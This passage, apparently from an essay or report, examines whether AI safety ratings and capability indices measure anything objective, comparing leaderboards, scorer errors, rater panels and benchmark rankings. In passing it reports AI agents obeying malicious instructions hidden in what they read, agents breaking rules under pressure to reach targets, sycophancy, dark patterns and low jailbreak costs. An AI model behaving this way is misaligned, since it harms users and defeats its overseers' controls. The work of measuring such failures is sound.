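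Ratings published without a total still depend on choices. The score for cheating is a mean over 25 scenarios, which weights them equally however serious the cheating is. Gray Swan also had to choose what to count as one unit of danger. Per attempt, Neon's safeguards against chemical misuse fail about four times as often as Astra's. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 76 per cent of the time with Astra and 99.7 per cent of the time with Neon, which is only about 1.3 times as often. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and developers can ban them, so these figures only illustrate how the unit affects the comparison.

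FAR.AI estimates how much a persistent attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that breaking the safeguards of the two weakest models tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost less than $300 each, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. A cost in dollars is easier to interpret than a score out of 100, but its importance depends on who might attack, since a cost of $14,000 would deter most teenagers while making little difference to a government.

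According to the announcement's subtitle, advanced AI is "only as safe as its weakest model". This is a claim about all the models together, like the reading of "Planes are safer now" that compares only the least safe planes. An attacker who can use any of the four will pick the easiest to defeat, so strengthening the best one does little to stop that attacker. The company that makes the strongest model could truthfully call it safer than the others without having done anything to reduce the total danger.

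FAR.AI also published a minimum standard, which sets a threshold for calling a model "safe" as well as a ranking. The standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, so no company can call it impossible to meet. But whether current industry practice is enough depends on how much harm would follow if the defences failed.

If a tester doesn't give an overall score, other people may supply one. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on what seems to be Gray Swan's tracker, and its headline adds "With Open Models Faring Worst". The headline refers to safety in general, but the article describes how models behave as autonomous agents.

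### Whether agreement makes a rating objective

Artificial Analysis limits its first index to harms it describes as "near universally condemned" and without any legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response to them is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. If everyone agrees that the included harms are harmful, there may seem to be no value judgement to dispute.

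There is a good case for this approach. A pacifist and a general can both accept that a model shouldn't help a terrorist make nerve gas, so both can use the result. If a rating mixed such failures with answers about politics, readers could blame any low score on the tester's opinions. A narrow rating can still be a good measurement of what it covers, and its publisher can state its limits. MLCommons, for example, states that its benchmark tests only the hazards listed in its standard, and that it uses single, artificial prompts instead of long conversations.

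One objection is that somebody still chose which harms to leave out, and omitted harms have a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis developed its list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and with support from more than twenty other organisations, most of them technology companies. It calls the result an *enterprise* risk taxonomy, and it started with the harms that the partners found most concerning. Parents or patients might have started with others. Artificial Analysis has left sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (tricks that steer users against their own interests) for a later version of the index. But Gray Swan, one of the partners, already tests for both, and reports a rate of 30.7 per cent for dark patterns in one Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which is far higher than the weapons rate of any model in the table above.

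The choice of harms can greatly affect a safety score. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models' average safety scores ranged from 52.4 to 86.2 per cent, a difference of 34 points. The models averaged 95.7 per cent on misinformation but 24.3 per cent on privacy and impersonation, a difference of 71 points. Those models are now out of date, and a harm on which every model did equally badly would lower all the scores without changing the order. But a reader who saw only the misinformation results would have had a very different impression of how safe the models were.

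Other testers count different harms. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, combined five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The Future of Life Institute uses *HELM Safety* as one of the benchmarks for its current harms grades, so those grades take some account of discrimination. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an index that weights its dimensions equally and draws on studies of authoritarian political bias, the falsification of history, and support for limits on human rights. These topics are close to the ideological matters that Artificial Analysis left out because they require judgement. EuroSafeAI could reply that human rights are also widely agreed on, at least formally.

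Testing companies could instead use the law to decide which harms count. *FORTRESS* does this in part, basing its category for organised crime on a US statute and a United Nations convention. Legislators have more authority to define harms than a testing company, and anyone can look up what they decided. However, laws differ between countries, and much of what people fear from a chatbot is legal, such as flattering a lonely man until he stops seeing his friends.

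On balance, restricting a rating to agreed harms makes it more objective, because it leaves fewer judgements that a reasonable reader would dispute. But the rating then supports only a claim about those harms, such as "Model E is safer against these four dangers", which rests on values that nearly everyone shares. Calling Model E "safer" without that qualification also requires judging that the omitted harms matter less or would put the models in the same order, and hardly anyone has agreed to that.

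### Conflicts inside a single harm

People can also agree that something is a harm and disagree about how a model should respond to it. Everyone condemns encouraging suicide, but if a man writes that he has been thinking about it, some people will want the model to decline and give a helpline number, while others will think that an abrupt refusal abandons him. A scorer that counts refusals gives the first response a better score. Hacking raises a similar problem, because security staff attack their own systems to find flaws before criminals do. A hacking request can therefore have a legitimate use, even though Artificial Analysis includes the category on the grounds that it has none.

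Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and concluded that these are normative, whereas ordinary benchmarks are descriptive. In their example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is better than the much older GPT-2 at writing and remembering facts, but one could judge it less safe because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't.

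They found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or only on pass or fail verdicts. These verdicts treat every failure as equally bad, so a vague hint counts as much as a complete set of instructions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they set the levels. The others rely on their builders' judgement or on labels from an AI model, or state no reason. Even a scale from 1 to 5 often gives only the order of the levels, not how far apart they are.

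Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for how often people really make each kind of request:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

They illustrate this with an older Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, and a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Applying the formula to their figures gives:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Calibrated frequency |
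|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.90% |

The model is weakest on violence when judged by refusal rates, but after the adjustment its largest problem is sexual content, by a factor of six. (The paper itself prints 1.15 per cent for violence and 0.12 per cent for sexual content, which doesn't fit its formula, so the two rows may have been mixed up.)

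But whether that is a problem depends on what the category contains. An adult who asks for an erotic story and someone who asks for sexual images of a colleague are both asking for sexual content. Many people see nothing wrong with the first request, but others think a model should never write such stories. The adjustment makes this disagreement more important, because the category people disagree about most now dominates the total. The adjustment also doesn't account for severity, even though one answer that leads to a death could matter more than thousands of erotic stories.

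### When people judge the same response differently

Someone has to judge whether a response is safe, or write the instructions for a program that does. Yu and colleagues warn that the choice of these raters can favour some groups' views without anyone noticing. The DICES dataset, released by Lora Aroyo and colleagues in 2023, was an early attempt to record differences between groups' views instead of averaging them. In one part, more than a hundred people in the United States rated each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. The dataset keeps each rating with the rater's age, gender and ethnicity, so researchers can compare groups.

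When a tester uses only a few raters, their verdict can differ from the majority view by chance. If 60 per cent of people would call a response unsafe, a panel of three people chosen at random will still call it safe, by majority vote, about 35 per cent of the time. Panels this small are not unusual. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, the original XSTest evaluation used two human annotators and an AI model. A tester can reduce this problem by recruiting more raters.

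Adding more raters doesn't solve the second problem, which is whom to recruit. Suppose 60 per cent of younger people and 30 per cent of older people would call a response unsafe. In a very large panel that is 70 per cent young, 51 per cent will call it unsafe. If the panel is 70 per cent old, only 39 per cent will. The majority verdict changes because the age mix is different, and chance plays almost no part.

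One remedy is to recruit a panel that matches the population. This makes sense for finding out what most people think, but it can be unfair if a response mainly affects a minority. If a joke about a small religious group seems harmless to most people but threatening to most of the group's members, a representative panel will rate it safe. Giving the group's members more weight or asking only experts would change that rating. Each of these choices needs a justification from outside the ratings.

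Detailed instructions can make raters agree more often. For each harmful request in *FORTRESS*, experts wrote four to seven questions about what would make a response harmful, and a panel of AI models uses them to score responses. Two laboratories that use the same questions should get similar scores, but this agreement shows only that the scorers are following the same instructions. If the experts had a narrow view of harm, every scorer will reproduce it.

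An average can also hide disagreement among experts. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, and acknowledges that their backgrounds shape their judgements. Suppose all seven reviewers gave one company a C, while another company received three As, one C and three Fs. Both would average 2.0. The reviewers agree that the first company is mediocre but disagree about whether the second is excellent or terrible, perhaps because they care about different indicators. Readers who could see the separate grades would have good reason to ask why the reviewers disagreed.

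## Whether safety tests agree on which model is safer

Two thermometers should agree on which of two rooms is warmer. If "safer" works like "warmer", different safety tests should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Researchers checked this repeatedly in 2026 and found that some tests agreed closely, while others produced almost unrelated rankings. Disagreement alone doesn't show that safety is a matter of judgement, because two thermometers also disagree when one is broken.

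### When two failure rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues accept a comparison of failure rates only if the quantities being estimated are worth comparing and the scores estimate them accurately. The first condition fails if testers count failures differently. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a request 1 per cent of the time. A tester who asks once has a 1 per cent chance of recording a failure, while a tester who asks 392 times and records a failure if any answer is unsafe has a 98 per cent chance. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known study had compared these two kinds of rate as if they were the same.

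The second condition can fail because of the prompts. One collection of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the collection's ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answers such prompts gets a worse score without being less safe.

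Scorers make mistakes too, and they may make more of them with one model than with another. Let $\alpha$ be the share of a model's responses that really are unsafe, $t$ the share of unsafe responses that the scorer catches, and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly marks as unsafe. On average, the measured rate is

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from the same paper, two models are equally safe, with $\alpha$ at 50 per cent for both, and the scorer is right about 80 per cent of each model's responses. Yet their measured rates are 46 per cent and 60 per cent. This would happen if, for instance, the scorer had $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$ with the first model but $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$ with the second. Testing more prompts wouldn't correct the error, and would make the tester more confident that one model is safer.

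Something similar happened in a comparison of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, put 225 prompts to each and measured the results in two ways:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scorer judged the attempt successful | 60.9% | 40.0% | 20.9 points |
| A person confirmed usable harmful content | 45.8% | 0% | 45.8 points |

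The automated scorer had often counted Claude's neatly structured refusals as compliance. Each company's model also scored the other's responses, so the two models had different scorers. The human figures have weaknesses too, because one author read each response once and kept no record of the individual decisions. But three other automated scorers, using a published set of instructions, also rated GPT-4o less safe. Claude therefore did better than GPT-4o on every measure, though the size of the gap varied.

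### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, examined how much of a safety score comes from the prompts and how much from the scorer. They took five benchmarks that all draw their lists of harms from AI companies' usage policies, and so appear to share a definition of harm. They paired each benchmark's prompts with each benchmark's scorer and tried all 25 combinations on 13 downloadable models: four ordinary chat models, three versions altered to stop them refusing, and six versions trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answers.

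The scorers had very different ideas of an unsafe answer. These are their results for one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What counts against the model | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |
| HEx-PHI | A high degree of compliance, on a scale from 1 to 5 | about 29% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
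| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving some sort of answer | 97% |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the effects of scorers and prompts using the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from their average. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when they changed only the scorer and 9.9 points when they changed only the prompts. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models. They call this result suggestive, because the sample was small, and a different set of five scorers might have differed less.

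One scorer could be stricter than another and still put the models in the same order. So Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the models under each combination of prompts and scorer, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it failed nearly everything. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two of the altered models always ranked among the four least safe. Most of the changes in rank were in the middle. The rank of one model trained for finance varied by nine places out of a possible twelve.

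Some movement in the middle of the ranking is expected, because a small change in the scoring can reorder models that have nearly the same unsafe rate. But companies choosing a model are usually comparing close competitors, so they need the least stable part of the ranking.

Agreement also varied by kind of harm. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how well different benchmarks agreed about the same harm, and how well the rankings for different harms agreed within one benchmark:

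| Kind of harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

If the benchmarks measure separate harms well, two benchmarks' rankings of models on fraud should match more closely than either benchmark's own rankings on fraud and on malware. Only four of the ten kinds of harm met this standard, all narrowly. For privacy, the ranking depended much more on the choice of benchmark than on the harm it was supposed to measure.

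The correlation of about 0.8 between scores on different harms suggests that models have a general tendency to refuse or comply, which affects their scores on almost everything. People who treat safety as a single quantity would predict this. However, three of the 13 models had lost much of their ability to refuse, and a few models that do badly on everything can raise every correlation. A comparison of 13 leading commercial models might not show the same pattern.

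### Tests of agents

Tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks, have agreed even less. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, gave four benchmarks to 12 models. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that a user asks for. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules when it is under pressure to reach a target. Some of the unsafe rates were:

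| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |

xAI's Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for the least safe on AgentDojo. A developer could cite AgentDojo to show that Grok is safer than Claude, and a competitor could cite ODCV-Bench to show the opposite.

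Li and colleagues summarised the agreement with a statistic called Kendall's W. To calculate it for the 11 models that completed every test, one adds up each model's four ranks. If the tests agree perfectly, the safest model has a total of 4, the next has 8, and so on up to 44. If they don't agree, high and low ranks cancel out, and the totals lie closer to the average of 24. With $R_i$ for a model's total and $\bar{R}$ for the average,

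$$W = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})^2}{\text{the value of that sum under perfect agreement}}$$

W is therefore 1 if all the tests give the same order. Li and colleagues found W = 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, which means that four unrelated rankings would give a W of at least 0.10 about 94 per cent of the time. Unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.25 on average, so these tests agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

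AgentDojo tests agents in several imaginary workplaces, such as a bank and a travel agency, and the models ranked in much the same order in four of them. Li and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The values ran from 0.76 to 0.92, so 88 to 96 per cent of pairs kept their order, ignoring ties. AgentDojo seems to measure something real and stable, but not the same thing as AgentHarm, so their disagreement doesn't show that the tests were careless.

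*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with older models. The models' results on AgentHarm had a rank correlation of 0.72 with their results on a separate test of whether models help with forbidden requests. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97, but the two tests score the same kind of behaviour and do seem to agree. The paper points out that tests of different behaviours should be expected to disagree, and that this doesn't make any of them invalid. But a model's score on one such test can't be used in place of its score on another.

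### Whether one number can stand for safety

Many ratings average several tests into one score. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, estimated how much such a score depends on the choice of tests. He gave six models questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, and collected 60,112 scored responses. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a question into smaller tasks.

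His main statistic for this is the generalizability coefficient:

$$G = \frac{\text{lasting differences between models}}{\text{lasting differences} + \text{differences due to the choice of tests and scaffolds}}$$

Both kinds of difference are measured as variances, or squared standard deviations. G is 1 if the gaps between the models' overall scores would stay the same whichever tests and scaffolds of these general kinds were used, and 0 if the gaps depend entirely on that choice. Gringras estimated G at 0.251, using the five models with complete results. His figures imply that the lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 points for the differences that come from the choice of tests and scaffolds.

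The 95 per cent interval for G runs from 0, which would make the average useless, to 0.879, which would make it very reliable. Leaving out the sycophancy test alone raises the estimate to 0.58. Five models are too few to settle whether an overall safety score is meaningful, but the study does show that nobody should rely on such a score before finding out how reliable it is. Gringras draws much the same conclusion.

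His clearest result is that scores depend on the form of the questions. When he gave the models the same questions as both multiple choice and open questions, scores on the three safety tests he compared changed by about 5 to 20 points. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 came first with multiple choice, but Claude Opus 4.6 came first with open questions. The two forms needed different scorers, so the models may not have behaved as differently as the scores suggest, but the ranking still changed even though both forms tested for the same fault.

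Even within one benchmark, an average can combine several attributes without anyone noticing. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether one attribute, a tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain which of 398 HarmBench items each of 81 models passed. They took the results from HELM Safety, the set of five benchmarks described earlier.

They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A pupil's total mark ignores the fact that some questions are harder than others. Item response theory instead estimates an ability $\theta$ for each pupil, a difficulty $b$ for each question, and a number $a$ for how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is then

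$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty of the question has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly. If $a$ is 1 and the pupil's ability is two units above the difficulty, the chance is 88 per cent. In the audit, the models are the pupils, and refusing a harmful request counts as a correct answer.

If a single ability explains models' answers, the test items have the same order of difficulty for every model. Suppose one model refuses to help with weapons but copies out song lyrics, and another does the reverse. No single scale fits both, because weapons items are easier than lyrics items for the first model and harder for the second. If many models differ like this, a theory with several abilities will predict their answers better.

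Stewart and colleagues tested this by hiding a fifth of the results and predicting them from the rest. The best version with one ability gave the hidden results an average probability of about 72 per cent. A version with three abilities gave them about 77 per cent and did better in all five repetitions. Both figures are geometric averages calculated from the paper's measure of error. The three abilities were for direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. Copyright was the most distinct, probably because even a model that rarely refuses can reproduce a song only if it has memorised it.

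Of HarmBench's 398 items, 100 are about copyright. A model that reproduced all 100 protected texts but refused every other request would score 75 per cent. A model that reproduced no protected texts but complied with 100 requests about things like weapons and cybercrime would get the same score, though few people would call the two equally safe.

A single scale still accounts for most of the improvement in prediction. Somebody who knew only that models pass 67 per cent of the items overall would give the hidden results an average probability of about 53 per cent. Using one scale raises that to 72 per cent, although part of the gain comes from knowing which items are hard, and using more than one scale raises it to 77 per cent. The abilities for direct requests and for requests inside longer texts also had a correlation of 0.785. So the audit shows that HarmBench doesn't measure exactly one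 thing, but suggests that models differ in a broad tendency to refuse.

Comparisons between developers can depend on whether ability is estimated as one overall score or as three separate ones. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same estimated overall ability, Stewart and colleagues found 13 items on which one company's models did better than the other's. When they estimated the three abilities separately, only one such item remained. Much of the apparent difference between the companies may therefore have come from mixing different kinds of item in one score, though the method can't rule out real differences in particular areas.

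### Why the tests disagree

Apart from scoring mistakes, tests can rank models differently for four reasons: chance, tests too easy or too hard to tell the models apart, differences in the attributes tested, and different judgements of what is harmful. These reasons have different consequences for whether "safer" is a measurement.

Chance explains some of the disagreement. On the 50 AgentHarm tasks that Li and colleagues used, one model had an unsafe rate of 10 per cent and another 20 per cent. Their intervals, 4 to 21 and 11 to 33 per cent, overlap a good deal, so another 50 tasks might well have reversed the order. Chance can also produce patterns that look meaningful. Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, those better at recognising harmless behaviour in records of other agents' work seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models,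 the correlation was 0.02.

Rare harms make this problem worse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a tester learns from seeing no failures in 520 requests. That result is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails on 1 request in 200 as from one that fails on 1 in 100. But it is only 1.3 times as likely from a model that fails on 1 in 2,000 as from one that fails on 1 in 1,000. Two models with failure rates this low could both pass the test, and the tester would still have almost no idea which was safer.

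Disagreement between tests that is due to chance doesn't support the view that safety depends on values. Astronomers' early measurements of the distance to the sun varied a great deal, even though the distance was a fact. Chance also can't explain all the disagreement. Grok's unsafe rate was 68 points higher than Claude's on AgentHarm but 60 points lower on AgentDojo, and these differences are far beyond the margins of error.

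A test on which nearly all models get the same score can't rank them. Three of the HELM Safety benchmarks had average pass rates of 92 to 94 per cent by 2026, a problem Kaiyom and colleagues foresaw in 2024. In Li and colleagues' comparison, ten of the 11 models used to calculate Kendall's W had an unsafe rate of zero on InjecAgent, and the other, Grok, failed one case out of 50. One of the four rankings therefore barely separated the models, which partly explains the low value of W. Such ties don't show that safety is subjective, and the remedy is a more sensitive test.

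Tests may also disagree because they measure different attributes. An eye test and a hearing test may put the same people in different orders, and both orders may be right. AgentHarm tests whether an agent obeys its user too readily, while AgentDojo tests whether it obeys strangers' hidden instructions, which is probably the main reason they disagree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that even benchmarks for the same kind of safety, such as bias, often ranked 53 models quite differently. They suggest that a single word may cover several attributes. Some tests may also measure something other than what their name suggests. Models' scores on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests.

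Defenders of measurement can accept all this, since each attribute may still be a matter of fact. Value judgments are needed only to decide how much each attribute counts toward overall safety. This problem of combining several harms gives the norm-laden view indirect support, and the disagreement between the tests shows only that the problem arises with real models.

Different judgements of what is harmful directly support the norm-laden view. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts that divided their scorers most. Some were questions about how surveillance cameras or data breaches could reveal private information. If a model explains this in general terms, a scorer that counts any ethical concern as harmful may call the answer unsafe, while a scorer that checks for usable details will call the same answer safe. A defender of measurement could say that the scorers measure two attributes,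 ethical concern and usable detail. But people who disagree about which attribute makes an answer unsafe are disagreeing about what matters, and more data won't settle that.

People differ in the same way. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about harm, is based on the finding that people with different values reach different verdicts, and it criticises the usual practice of treating these differences as noise and averaging them away. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, raters disagreed about whether the response was harmful in 143 of 525 cases. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet when they judged the prompts, they ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. They agreed about which kinds of harm are worse but disagreed about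 where harm begins.

Raters can give different scores for reasons other than their values. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated how harmful or offensive AI-generated images were on a scale from 0 to 4. When asked about harm to themselves, Black raters gave an average of 1.2 and white raters 0.77. When asked about harm to other people, they gave averages of 1.35 and 1.15, a gap less than half as large. Some raters may have been correctly reporting that the images hurt them more. How much an image hurts each group is a fact, but a tester who has to give it a single score must still decide how much each group's hurt counts.

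However, the rankings agreed at the extremes. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison, Gemma 2 stayed near the top and two of the altered models stayed near the bottom under every combination of prompts and scorers. This would be a remarkable coincidence if "safer" meant whatever each tester wanted. We would expect it if some models are safer than others by any reasonable standard, in which case the choice among those standards doesn't change which model in such a pair is safer.

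How much this agreement proves depends on how independent the tests were. All five benchmarks started from company policies, and three of the four scorers used in the ranking relied on the same AI model, GPT-4o mini, so they could share its mistakes. It is also easy to find that a model is unsafe after somebody has removed its refusals. But an easy comparison can still be factual, and critics who call every safety ranking arbitrary have no good explanation for this one.

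### What the researchers recommend

The proposed remedies address different causes of disagreement. To deal with chance, Li and colleagues want testers to repeat their tests and publish margins of error, and Kaur wants them to calculate beforehand what they could conclude from a test of a given size. To deal with tests that no longer separate the models, Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend regularly checking scorers against current models' answers. A scorer that worked well on blunt refusals may make mistakes when models start to refuse politely and at length.

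Stewart and colleagues propose that testers check whether a score reflects a single attribute before using it to compare models. This check requires only the results for each item, which many benchmarks already publish. Khan and Hadfield-Menell would limit each claim to the kinds of harm for which there is good evidence, so a tester might call a model safer on fraud and make no claim about privacy. Gringras proposes testing each model in the configuration people will use.

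Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers first define what they are measuring, then check that answering the prompts really would be harmful, and report the scorer's accuracy separately for each model. When the scorer treats models differently, a tester can correct for it:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured rate} - f}{t - f}$$

For the two equally safe models in the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which both equal 50 per cent. But to find $t$ and $f$, somebody has to decide which responses in a sample are truly unsafe, so the correction removes the scorer's errors only relative to that person's judgement.

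Khan and Hadfield-Menell address disagreements about what is harmful by asking testers to publish the scorer, its instructions, its threshold and the alternatives they considered, and to show whether the result would hold under a reasonable change of scorer. Li and colleagues also propose that the field adopt a common set of eight to ten benchmarks, which would make results easier to compare and stop developers from picking the test that makes their models look best. Published rankings would also agree more, but partly because everyone had adopted the same choices. If the common set left out privacy, every tester who used it could agree on which model was safer, but a customer who cared mainly about privacy would have no reason to rely on their conclusion.

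## Whether "more capable" is a more objective comparison than "safer"

"Capable" is a multidimensional adjective, as "safe" is. If one translator speaks ten languages passably and another speaks two perfectly, which one is more capable depends on what the employer needs. Anyone who ranks AI models by capability likewise needs a list of tasks and a rule for combining the results.

"More capable" and "safer" do differ in one way. A capability is something a model can do, whether or not it ever does it, while "safer" is mostly about what a model does, or would do, when people use it. One success can therefore prove a capability, but no number of harmless answers proves that a model will never give a harmful one. Safety is even harder to test when nobody has thought of the harm yet. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks in their study test for known risks with prepared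 triggers, and that only two test for entirely unforeseen ones.

This advantage is smaller for comparisons. Calling one model more capable than another usually means that it succeeds more often or on harder tasks, and testers have to sample tasks to find that out, just as safety testers sample prompts. A model can also be more capable than another without being capable enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI gives its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's capability ranking.

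### Putting many tests on one scale

That ranking is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks. A simple average would mislead, because developers tested older models on easy benchmarks and newer ones on hard benchmarks. Epoch instead uses item response theory, the method for exams described in the previous section. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the same formula, with models in place of pupils and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Epoch uses the scores to estimate each model's capability together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope. The slope is how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty.

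Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark. A middle model scores 90 per cent on the easy benchmark and 20 per cent on a hard one, and a new model scores 70 per cent on the hard one. Nobody has given the old and new models the same test. But if we set the old model's capability at 0 and both benchmarks' slopes at 1, the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0, the middle model's capability is 2.2, the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3.6 and the new model's capability is 4.4. The new model should therefore score about 99 per cent on the easy benchmark.

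Epoch then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The result is an interval scale, like Celsius, so a model at 160 isn't twice as capable as one at 80. The effect of a given difference on benchmark scores also varies by benchmark. If one model scores 50 per cent on ARC-AGI, a visual-puzzle benchmark with a steep slope, a model two points higher on Epoch's scale should score about 60 per cent. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same two-point difference should raise the score from 50 per cent to only about 54.

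A single capability scale works only if the benchmarks have roughly the same order of difficulty for every model. It fails badly when people are added. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore replaces the single scale with four.

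Models differ less from one another than from people, but a single score can still hide differences that matter to a buyer. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Epoch AI doesn't weight the benchmarks by hand, but choosing which ones to include has a similar effect to weighting them. Adding ten mathematics benchmarks would probably have widened Astra's lead, and adding ten programming benchmarks might have reversed it. When Epoch launched the index, it said it planned to let users pick their own benchmarks, "in case you disagree with our choices".

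### An index with chosen weights

Artificial Analysis, which publishes the safety index discussed earlier, also publishes an Intelligence Index and chooses both its tests and their weights. Version 5, launched in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), gives knowledge work, coding, science and general questions a quarter of the weight each. Artificial Analysis could have weighted the same test results differently.

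The company revises the index often, and in September 2026 the revisions changed the order of the leading models within a week, although the models themselves had not changed. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's new model a score of 61. That was no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, five points below Claude Fable 5.1, and behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, in which Astra was four points ahead of Sol and second only to Fable 5.1. Another version followed on 7 September, and two days later Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1*, a French comparison, reported that the two models were tied at 53.

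The individual test results suggest why Astra moved ahead of Sol. Astra scored about 80 rating points lower than Sol on the test of office tasks that carried the most weight in June. The new version added a test of long office projects, on which Astra scored about 80 points higher than Sol, and a test of reading long documents, on which Astra scored 33.2 per cent and Sol 28.2 per cent.

Artificial Analysis had sound reasons for the revision. It dropped a science test on which the best models had nearly reached the maximum, and doubled the weight of tests whose questions or answers are private, so that developers can't train for them. Some revisions also change very little. After an August upgrade to the AI models that grade answers, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that rankings were "largely consistent". But a reader who saw only the scores from 3 and 4 September could have mistaken the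 change in the test for an improvement in the model.

The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader, which matters for policy, was 3 points under the previous version and 12 under version 5. Points on the two versions are not the same unit, so the gap didn't necessarily quadruple. Still, people who disagree about whether open models have nearly caught up would prefer different versions.

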